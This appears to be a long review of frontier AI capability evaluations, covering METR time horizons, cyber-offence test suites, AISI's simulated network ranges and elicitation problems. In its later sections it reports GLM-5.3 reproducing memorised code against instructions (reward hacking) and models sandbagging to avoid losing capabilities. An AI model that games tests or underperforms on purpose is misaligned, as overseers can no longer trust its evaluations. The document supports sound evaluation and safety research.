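But even a rough estimate can be informative. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out at about 12 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too low, while warning against taking the 12 hours literally. An evaluator can use such an estimate to judge whether progress is faster than expected. It is much less useful for deciding whether a model is just above or just below a fixed limit, which is the kind of decision that thresholds in developers' safety policies are used for.

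### What a time horizon does not mean

A model's two-hour horizon refers to the time people would need for a task. The model itself may take less time, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one long task, because many people or models could share the work. Its typical long task is closer to fixing a complicated program in which each repair reveals another fault.

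The 50% success rate is also an average over quite different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore help with only some tasks of that length.

Critics sometimes ask for a horizon at 99% reliability, since few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. METR replies that measuring this would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which accurate human completion times are harder to get. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons follow similar trends. The 50% horizon may be more relevant for some dangers, because a model that tries to escape its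 developer's control might need to succeed only once.

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. They are self-contained, with clear goals and scores that a program can calculate. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge that nobody has written down, and results that are hard to judge. METR accepts this objection, and its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Later work found that agents' scores dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR therefore rejects the idea that a model with an eight-hour horizon could do any job that people do in eight-hour days.

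Tests on ordinary office work support this caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The evidence comes from a single workplace, but the models tested included some of the strongest available in late 2026.

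METR's main defence is that the growth trend holds in other fields even if the time horizons differ. In follow-up work, it compared software with other fields and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If that is right, a model could have a horizon of days in programming and minutes in another kind of work, with both growing at a similar rate.

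### Claude Mythos 5: no upper bound

By June 2026, METR needed a quicker way to test models that had become too capable for its tasks. For its pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model only on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them in research and development, hoping to find an upper bound on the model's ability. If a model regularly fails tasks of a certain difficulty, an evaluator can argue that it could not do something harder, such as carrying out a research project without help.

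Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks and completed some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. Because Mythos 5 did so well, METR concluded that it could not use these tasks to set an upper bound on the model's capabilities, and that it would have to develop more hard tasks to set one through testing alone.

On difficult tasks, the model occasionally misread detailed instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information, mistakes that can waste weeks of competent work if a researcher makes them at the start of a project.

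METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks". It also thought the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, and a little additional information from Anthropic supported this view. METR said it would need more time, tests and information from the developer to be more confident.

The conclusion seems reasonable, but it depends less on measurement than METR's earlier evaluations did. When the tasks no longer show the upper limit of a model's abilities, the evaluator has to rely on a few observed weaknesses, the assumption that progress has continued at its usual pace, and what the developer chooses to share. The assumption about pace is a particular problem for an early warning, which is most valuable when progress suddenly speeds up.

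### Claude Opus 5.5: five tasks and two questions

METR's evaluations over the next few months relied even more on information from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on material from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of its team that tracks AI research capabilities. METR gave less weight to its own tests, one of which, Sunlight, requires an agent to carry out open-ended research and write a report on it.

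In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, METR asked whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Tests of the model directly help answer the first question. Even perfect tests could not answer the second without evidence from Anthropic, because it is about what happened inside the company.

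METR had access to the model through Anthropic's API for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. This is real AI research on a small scale, and the result is easy to measure. Another was Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which uses a collection of rated arguments to test how well a model reasons about concepts. The two tasks complement each other because a model could be excellent at speeding up a program but poor at judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

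METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version for the system card. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic rated the model's research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. It found that the model was still far from able to replace its scientists and engineers, and its internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development over a sustained period. Anthropic said that findings from external testing were consistent with this.

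"Consistent" is a modest claim. Five tasks in ten days could have turned up evidence against Anthropic's conclusion, such as the model doing outstanding research on its own, but they could not establish how fast the company was working. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's speed later that autumn, using much more internal information.

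METR's next pre-deployment evaluation shows how quickly such findings can become outdated. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, one day after the release of Opus 5.5. It judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and based this mainly on a strong result on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

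### The November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published new results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update's title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR responded to two of the main objections to the time-horizon chart by adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

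The exponential growth continued on the longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase per year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR originally found.

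Longer tasks help with the shortage at the top of the scale, but it is harder to measure how long people take to complete them. If four people each spent a 40-hour week on one task, METR would have to pay for 160 hours of skilled work to time it, and some of them would probably fail. METR understandably relies on estimates here, so the horizons of the strongest models now depend more on experts' guesses about how long such work would take.

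Models did much less well on tasks that required judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

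Models still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The newer rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR set the bar below usefulness. Faisal wrote that no model cleared the bar on work that requires judgement. The press accounts agree that models are much weaker here than in programming, but these accounts are a poor basis for judging how close the best models are to an acceptable standard.

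This gap matters a great deal for the danger of automated AI research. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, when a program can check its answers. Training a model to choose research directions this way is harder, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. If models' judgement improves slowly, AI research will still need people even when models can do nearly all of the programming. But if it improves along with the checkable skills, after some delay, the current weakness is only temporarily reassuring. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned claims about AI progress, welcomed the more open-ended tests and said much more work is needed.

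Developers' internal data has intensified the dispute. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original collection, which are easier to do and to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

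Naam's comparison uses extrapolations from other benchmark scores, so the large ratios do not reflect errors in METR's own measurements. METR had also said beforehand that horizons would vary enormously between kinds of work. Its reply is less convincing against another of Naam's findings, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. METR's defence of its chart depends on horizons growing at the same rate in other kinds of work. Four months of data from one company are too little to refute that, but a longer record of such slow growth would be a strong reason to doubt that the chart can be used as a warning of automated research.

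### Measuring the effect on researchers

Because of these difficulties, METR has also tried to measure directly how much AI speeds up people's work. When it surveyed 349 technical workers, the median answers implied that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR saw reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. Timing people is more objective than surveying them, but it has also become harder. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, which makes it unclear how much time any one task took.

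METR's pilot study from the end of November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this by giving everyone the same task. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

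The participants could supply the judgement that the models lack, so the study is closer to how researchers use AI than a test of an agent working alone. However, it covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure. It also compares two AI models, so it shows how much faster people worked with the newer one but not how long they would have needed without AI.

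## Testing what models can do in cyberattacks

Hacking is easier to score than research because a program can usually check whether a break-in worked. This has let evaluators make their cyber tests steadily more realistic and still get clear results. The tests now range from written questions to attacks on whole simulated networks, and each kind matches a different threat.

### Questions and puzzles

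The earliest tests were multiple-choice questions about computer security, according to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*. These tests are relevant to the threat of a novice attacker using the model as a reference book. That threat is fairly mild, because textbooks contain much of the same knowledge and a model that can describe an attack may be unable to carry it out.

Capture-the-flag challenges require the model to act, and it succeeds only if it finds the hidden text. The corresponding threat is that an attacker could use a model to do one technical job that would otherwise require a specialist. Many of these challenges come from competitions between human hackers, so evaluators can use the human results to measure difficulty. *Cybench* (2024), a widely used collection, rates each task by how long the first human team took to solve it, from two minutes to about a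 day.

This resembles METR's use of human times, but the fastest team's time is a rougher guide. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* notes that teams choose which challenges to attempt first, live in different time zones and sometimes wait hours for a computer to finish a calculation. It adds that some competitions attract stronger teams than others.

Capture-the-flag challenges are also becoming too easy. gentic.news reported that GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% of the AI Security Institute's expert-level set, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, an appeal on behalf of the human competitions, explains that this ruins the scoring because a challenge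 is either solved or unsolved. When every strong competitor solves nearly everything, the remaining differences come mostly from luck or from how many tokens each could afford.

### Finding flaws in software

In a more demanding kind of test, the model must find a flaw in a piece of software, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), or do both. It succeeds if the exploit makes the software do something it should forbid. The threat is an attacker with a steady supply of zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed.

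Evaluators can reuse published flaws, but the model may have read about them during training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark and 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the drop may be due to memory, but the recent flaws could also be harder to exploit, and it's impossible to tell from the two scores alone.

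Irregular's FrontierCyber suite avoids published answers by using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model receives an objective that a program can verify, but Irregular does not plant a flaw or prepare a route to the objective. Some challenges require finding a new flaw, while others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic setting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

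The successes included new flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular is disclosing them privately to the makers. In the browser test, Irregular had turned off one of the browser's main protections, and a real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past it. The database flaw alone could have let an attacker run commands on a vulnerable server they could reach over the network, even if it ran the latest release available at the time.

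Irregular ran two other suites on the same models. Atomic Challenges are short, well-defined tasks that each test one skill. CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks with many dependent steps.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
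| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

In the FrontierCyber rows, GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and below the elite level its predictions seem to have been a poor guide to how hard the challenges were for these models. A statement that a model "can solve hard challenges" is therefore less informative than it sounds, though the growth in the total from 34 to 86 is solid evidence of progress.

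### Attacks with many steps

An intruder has to find a way in, learn the network's layout, move between machines and recover from mistakes. Cyber ranges test whether a model can do all of this in sequence. The model succeeds if it reaches a final objective, such as control of a particular system. The threat is that an attacker would need to supply little more than a target, because the model could either work alone or guide an unskilled person through the whole operation.

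Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was building its own ranges because capture-the-flag challenges were unrealistic and too simple for advanced models, and rarely included the monitoring that defenders use. But ranges are expensive, and few are open to other researchers. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) identify the lack of open, reproducible ranges with several machines as a constraint on the field and offer a set of their own.

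To build CyScenarioBench, Irregular studies real incidents and identifies the decisions the attackers made and the constraints they faced. It turns these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step. It then builds a new simulated network around the tree. Some networks include monitoring tools that react to the attacker, or simulated employees who may fall for a deception. Irregular keeps the scenarios private.

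Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces a live company and that its instruments may miss small errors that build up over a long attack. It also does not yet fully cover teams of models working together, which limits what it can show about attackers who run many agents at once.

At first, the long scenarios revealed differences between models that the short tasks did not. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex found that the model performed strongly on individual tasks but did not complete any scenarios. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios at least once. Connecting the steps of an attack had been the main weakness of AI attackers, but this evidence suggests that defenders can no longer rely on it.

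### Scoring difficulty with SOLVE

A success rate means little unless readers know how hard the tasks were. Irregular created SOLVE to rate the difficulty of a challenge without paying people to attempt it. Someone who knows the intended solution rates four things from 0 to 10: how hard it is to analyse the code, to find the flaw and to exploit it, and how much specialist knowledge the solver needs. The overall score is close to the highest of the four. Newcomers to security research should be able to solve challenges rated below 4, experienced researchers those below 7, and experts those below 9.

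Irregular checked SOLVE against 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition with more than 2,000 registered teams. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge (on a logarithmic scale) and 72% of the variation in how long the first team took to solve it. That is a good result for a method that doesn't require running a competition. But the sample was small and Irregular chose it, and the scores depend on judgement, so two experts may rate the same challenge differently.

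SOLVE cannot rate a challenge whose flaw nobody has found yet, because the judge has to know the solution. It therefore cannot be used for the zero-day part of FrontierCyber, which is probably the most important part for security.

For long attacks, Irregular has extended the method to rate four further abilities: gathering information, staying hidden, deceiving people and planning. A judge scores each step on every ability except planning, which gets a single score for the whole operation. The formula in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* is:

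total = *P* / 5 + ln(e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + … + e^*s*ₙ − (*n* − 1))

Here *P* is the planning score, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores of the steps and *n* is the number of steps. Because the formula adds exponentials, one hard step counts for much more than several trivial ones. Subtracting *n* − 1 ensures that a step with a score of zero adds nothing.

Irregular's worked example is a published ten-step exercise modelled on APT29, a hacking group that many experts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step scored 3.4, the next hardest 3.0, and one late step 0.8. The ten steps add about 4.6 to the total. Planning scored 4.2, which is divided by 5 to add another 0.84, for a total of 5.4.

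Every step in this operation is therefore easy enough for a newcomer, yet the operation as a whole falls in the range for an experienced researcher. That fits the finding that GPT-5.2-Codex could do the parts of an attack but not the whole. But the total depends on how the judge divides the operation. Ten steps scored 3.0 each come to about 5.3 before planning is counted, and twenty such steps come to 5.9. Dividing an attack into smaller steps raises the total unless the scores of the steps fall enough to compensate. Irregular calls the total coarse and publishes the score of each step beside it.

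### GLM-5.3: three scenarios and a broken rule

In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu AI) said its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone can now download the model. Irregular tested the official release on 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios and published the results in October.

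Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved through simulated networks, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own tools. GPT-6 Astra did much better, completing nine out of ten, although the two models faced different numbers of scenarios.

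GLM-5.3 also refused none of the tasks. Irregular tested the same version that a criminal would download, whereas OpenAI can use refusals and filters to restrict what the public does with GPT-6 Astra. The three scenarios that GLM-5.3 completed may therefore be better evidence of the attacks that organisations face today than nine completed by a model whose developer controls access to it.

Irregular separately tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Irregular found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs. In some runs it supplied an early clue, and in others it supported a conclusion the model had already reached. A model that has memorised the original code can compare it with the altered version, and the planted flaw will be one of the differences.

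Those tests did not prohibit models from using memory, but relying on it makes the scores a poor guide to real ability. A genuine zero-day is usually in the original code too, so there is no clean version to compare it with. Cutting off internet access does not help, because the knowledge is in the model.

In another set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular regards this as reward hacking, a form of cheating. A program that checked only the answers would have recorded these runs as successes. Irregular had also seen memorised code affect results from closed models, so evaluators probably need newly written code for such tests instead of relying on instructions not to use memorised code.

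### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The designers deliberately left a route through the network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range.

The model did so in three of ten attempts, and a newer version later succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, although press reports disagree on whether it succeeded twice or three times.

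Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete an attack, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it will succeed. If the attempts are independent, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck. The first success was still important because it ended the assumption that models could not complete such an attack without help.

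### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the American security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The work took five months.

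The most important difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route in Zero Energy, so the agent had to find a weakness that the test's designers did not know about. A planted route guarantees that a test has a solution and probably makes it look somewhat like other puzzles.

The defences were also much stronger. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts, protections for internal traffic, and automated security software on its machines. An agent started with a connection to the network but no login details. It succeeded if it obtained a specific credential that gave administrative control of the research section. AISI gave it this objective but no other guidance.

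AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled and published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | – | $429 | $168 |

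An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly rejects the comparison some reports made between that time and the five months AISI needed to build the test, because building a test and passing it are different tasks. The difficulty of Zero Energy is uncertain because nobody has published how long a team of human experts would need to solve it. AISI considers it significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference.

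Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence than three in ten. The same calculation as before gives a true success rate of at least about 74%. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, and AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

AISI also reported that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

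### What this means for a defended organisation

Zero Energy shows that careful configuration and automated protection do not reliably keep out a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. It does not show that the model would get past a security team, because no person or AI system was monitoring the range for suspicious activity, disconnecting machines or changing passwords. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, and a competent team might notice an intruder in that time, especially one experimenting on its systems.

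Irregular's results give some support to this doubt. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on two of the three groups of Atomic Challenges but only 52% on avoiding detection, the ability that Zero Energy left out. That score was practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though the two models had completely different results on Zero Energy, and avoiding detection was the ability that improved least in Irregular's tests. However, these tasks are short, and a model might hide better or worse during a long attack.

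AISI also made the range easier by misconfiguring the network, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details, but they were in a similar position to an attacker who already had a foothold. The results are therefore good evidence of how well the models can move through a network, but much weaker evidence of how well they can get into one.

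AISI also had to turn off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, which most organisations now rely on to manage logins. A larger network gives an attacker more ways in but also more to search through, so it is hard to say whether a more realistic size would have helped or hindered the models.

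These limits help explain why the two evaluators' findings seem to conflict. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI found that the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. Irregular's targets were individual products, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of those in the elite group. AISI's target was a well-configured network with some protections missing. An attacker may not have to defeat the strongest product in a network if there is a weakness in how the parts fit together.

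This distinction matters because OpenAI defines its highest level of cyber risk, Critical, in two alternative ways. A model qualifies if it can either produce working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said its results, which are relevant mainly to the second definition, supported the Critical rating. According to Thesis9, OpenAI's system card of 17 November rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical.

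For organisations with weak security, the older range, The Last Ones, may be the better guide. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC said in November it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. The agency attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Such attackers do not need to do original research on a hardened network. Their targets can be weakly defended companies, which resemble The Last Ones, a range that a model first completed in April.

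The stronger abilities may not remain exclusive to closed models for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, an open model with the hacking ability of GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3's modest scenario results suggest it could take longer, but security teams planning for the next year should probably not count on that.

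### After the hardest test

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded in every attempt at Zero Energy, so comparing their capabilities requires other measures, such as time and cost. The newer model took a little over a third as long and cost about 40% as much per attempt ($168, compared with $429). These differences matter to attackers, because a criminal with enough money for one attempt with the older model could make two with the newer one. However, cost is an imperfect measure of ability, since a developer can change its prices without changing the model.

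AISI plans to include two starting points in the next version of the range, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside, to separate two questions that its configuration error mixed together. It also expects to test models from other developers. Until then, it will be unclear whether OpenAI's models are ahead on this kind of attack or were just the first strong models tested on it.

The largest gap is the lack of a defender who responds. Adding one would make the test more realistic and let it distinguish between strong models again. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* favours contests in which competitors attack and defend against each other, because such contests have no maximum score. An AI defender could improve along with the AI attackers. But results would then depend on the quality of the defence, so evaluators would have to keep a fixed version of the defender to compare models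 from different years.

AISI also did not measure how much the models help a human attacker. It expects that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the agent away from dead ends could all improve on its results. Many real attackers will guide the agent like this, so testing a model alone may understate the danger from a skilled criminal who uses it.

Evaluators can test models on current commercial software instead of building their own targets. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the elite challenges in FrontierCyber and left most of the medium and hard ones unsolved, and new products and updates keep adding targets. But when a model finds a new flaw, the evaluator must warn the software's maker and keep the details secret, so outsiders cannot check the result. The targets also change as their makers fix them, so two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same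 versions. For this reason, Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a single fixed version of FrontierCyber. Tracking progress over several years would require preserving old versions, but by then newer models may have learned the flaws in them.

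## Whether a test score shows what a model can do

A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. GPT-6 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network, so it has that ability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, but it might have succeeded under other test conditions.

Developers usually have to justify releasing a model by pointing to what it could not do. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had not produced a complete working exploit against well-protected real software, and counted this as evidence that the model was below the Critical level of cyber risk. It also called its capability results a lower bound, because further training, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more capability.

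The argument "the model failed, so it cannot do it" depends on four premises:

1. The elicitation was good enough to bring out the model's full ability.
2. The model tried.
3. The tasks were hard enough to reach the limit of its ability, but no harder than the danger they stand for.
4. The scoring was sound.

If one of these is false, the model's failure is no longer good evidence that it lacks the ability, though it may still lack it.

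### Scaffolds, budgets and repeated attempts

Using the same scaffold for every model makes scores easier to compare, but tailoring the scaffold to each model is more likely to show that model at its best. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but METR's warning about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol concerned runs on METR's general ReAct scaffold. The software around a model does not always affect scores much. When METR changed its evaluation infrastructure in January 2026, the switch explained only a relatively small share of the changes in its time horizon estimates.

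A model's score can depend on how much it is allowed to spend. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) examines finished runs on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, and calculates which would still have succeeded under a lower spending limit. Success rose with both dollars and tokens, but very unevenly. On BOTS v1, a defensive test in which agents investigate security logs, extra money often paid for more searches after the agent had missed the key evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on that test at a lower cost than some weaker runs.

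Cutting finished runs short shows how a model would have scored with a smaller budget, but not with a larger one. If the success rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, the score partly reflects how much the evaluator budgeted. OpenAI therefore plots many of its results against reasoning effort or the number of tokens.

A model that seems unable to do a task may succeed if given more attempts. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in two of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 20%, an evaluator who made only three attempts would have had a 51% chance of seeing only failures. Even ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 31%.

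In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 28% success on the long attacks in CyScenarioBench, and in the same runs it solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once. The average is more relevant when defenders would catch an attacker after one mistake, but the count of solved scenarios is a better guide to the danger when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, because one success is then enough.

A model's published success rate also depends on the version of the test. In OpenAI's July system card, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or about 10%. In Irregular's later comparison with GPT-6 Astra, Sol solved 34 of 226, or about 15%. The two sets of challenges were different, so the increase cannot measure the effect of better elicitation.

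### Refusals and safeguards-off versions

Refusals can make a capable model look weak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the clearest recent measurement of this effect, from a biology test. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the expert baseline of 80%. Its safety training had led it to refuse some questions and give deliberately incomplete answers to others. When OpenAI counted those responses as correct, the score rose to 90%.

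The 90% is a deliberately cautious estimate, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, instead leaves refused questions out of its scores. That avoids treating refusals as knowledge but assumes the model would have done about as well on the refused questions as on the others.

A version of a model with its safeguards turned off lets evaluators measure what the model can do instead of guessing. This is especially useful in long hacking tests, where a single refusal can end an attack the model could have finished. Both AISI and METR had such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

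Removing refusals does not always raise the score. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, while a version trained to be helpful without refusing scored 0.35. On another biological prediction test, the non-refusing version scored slightly higher, 0.45 against 0.42. These gaps may be noise, or the extra training may have changed more than the refusals. Testing both versions and reporting the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test, is safer than assuming the non-refusing version is stronger.

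### Whether the model tried

Better scaffolds and larger budgets do not help if the model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. A model might do this if it learned that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 would sometimes sandbag to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal. The goals testers put in the model's instructions strongly affected its deceptive behaviour. The result shows that a model can sandbag when it has a reason to, but not that GPT-5 did so in ordinary capability tests.

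Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* records evidence of sandbagging by a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer questions incorrectly.

Such a test compares scores with and without the incentive, so it would miss a model that underperformed equally in both conditions. The underlying difficulty, according to *Propensities Please* (2026), is that sandbagging is a gap between a model's score and its true ability, which may be unknown.

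The researchers give the model a plainly harmless test but present it as the "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery", a fictional test of dangerous abilities. A note before each question says that models scoring above a ceiling will have the ability removed. The researchers also train the model on invented documents that support the story. They can then compare its answers with and without the note. This setup makes the incentive to score low more believable than a single sentence in a prompt would, although the model might still realize the story is false.

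*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gets around the problem of unknown ability by creating models whose behaviour one team already knows. A red team trained five models. Some underperformed under certain conditions, while others performed normally but were designed to confuse the investigators. A blue team then estimated how likely each model was to be sandbagging on each task, and its mistakes could be counted. However, a model that learned to underperform by itself might leave different traces from one deliberately trained to do so.

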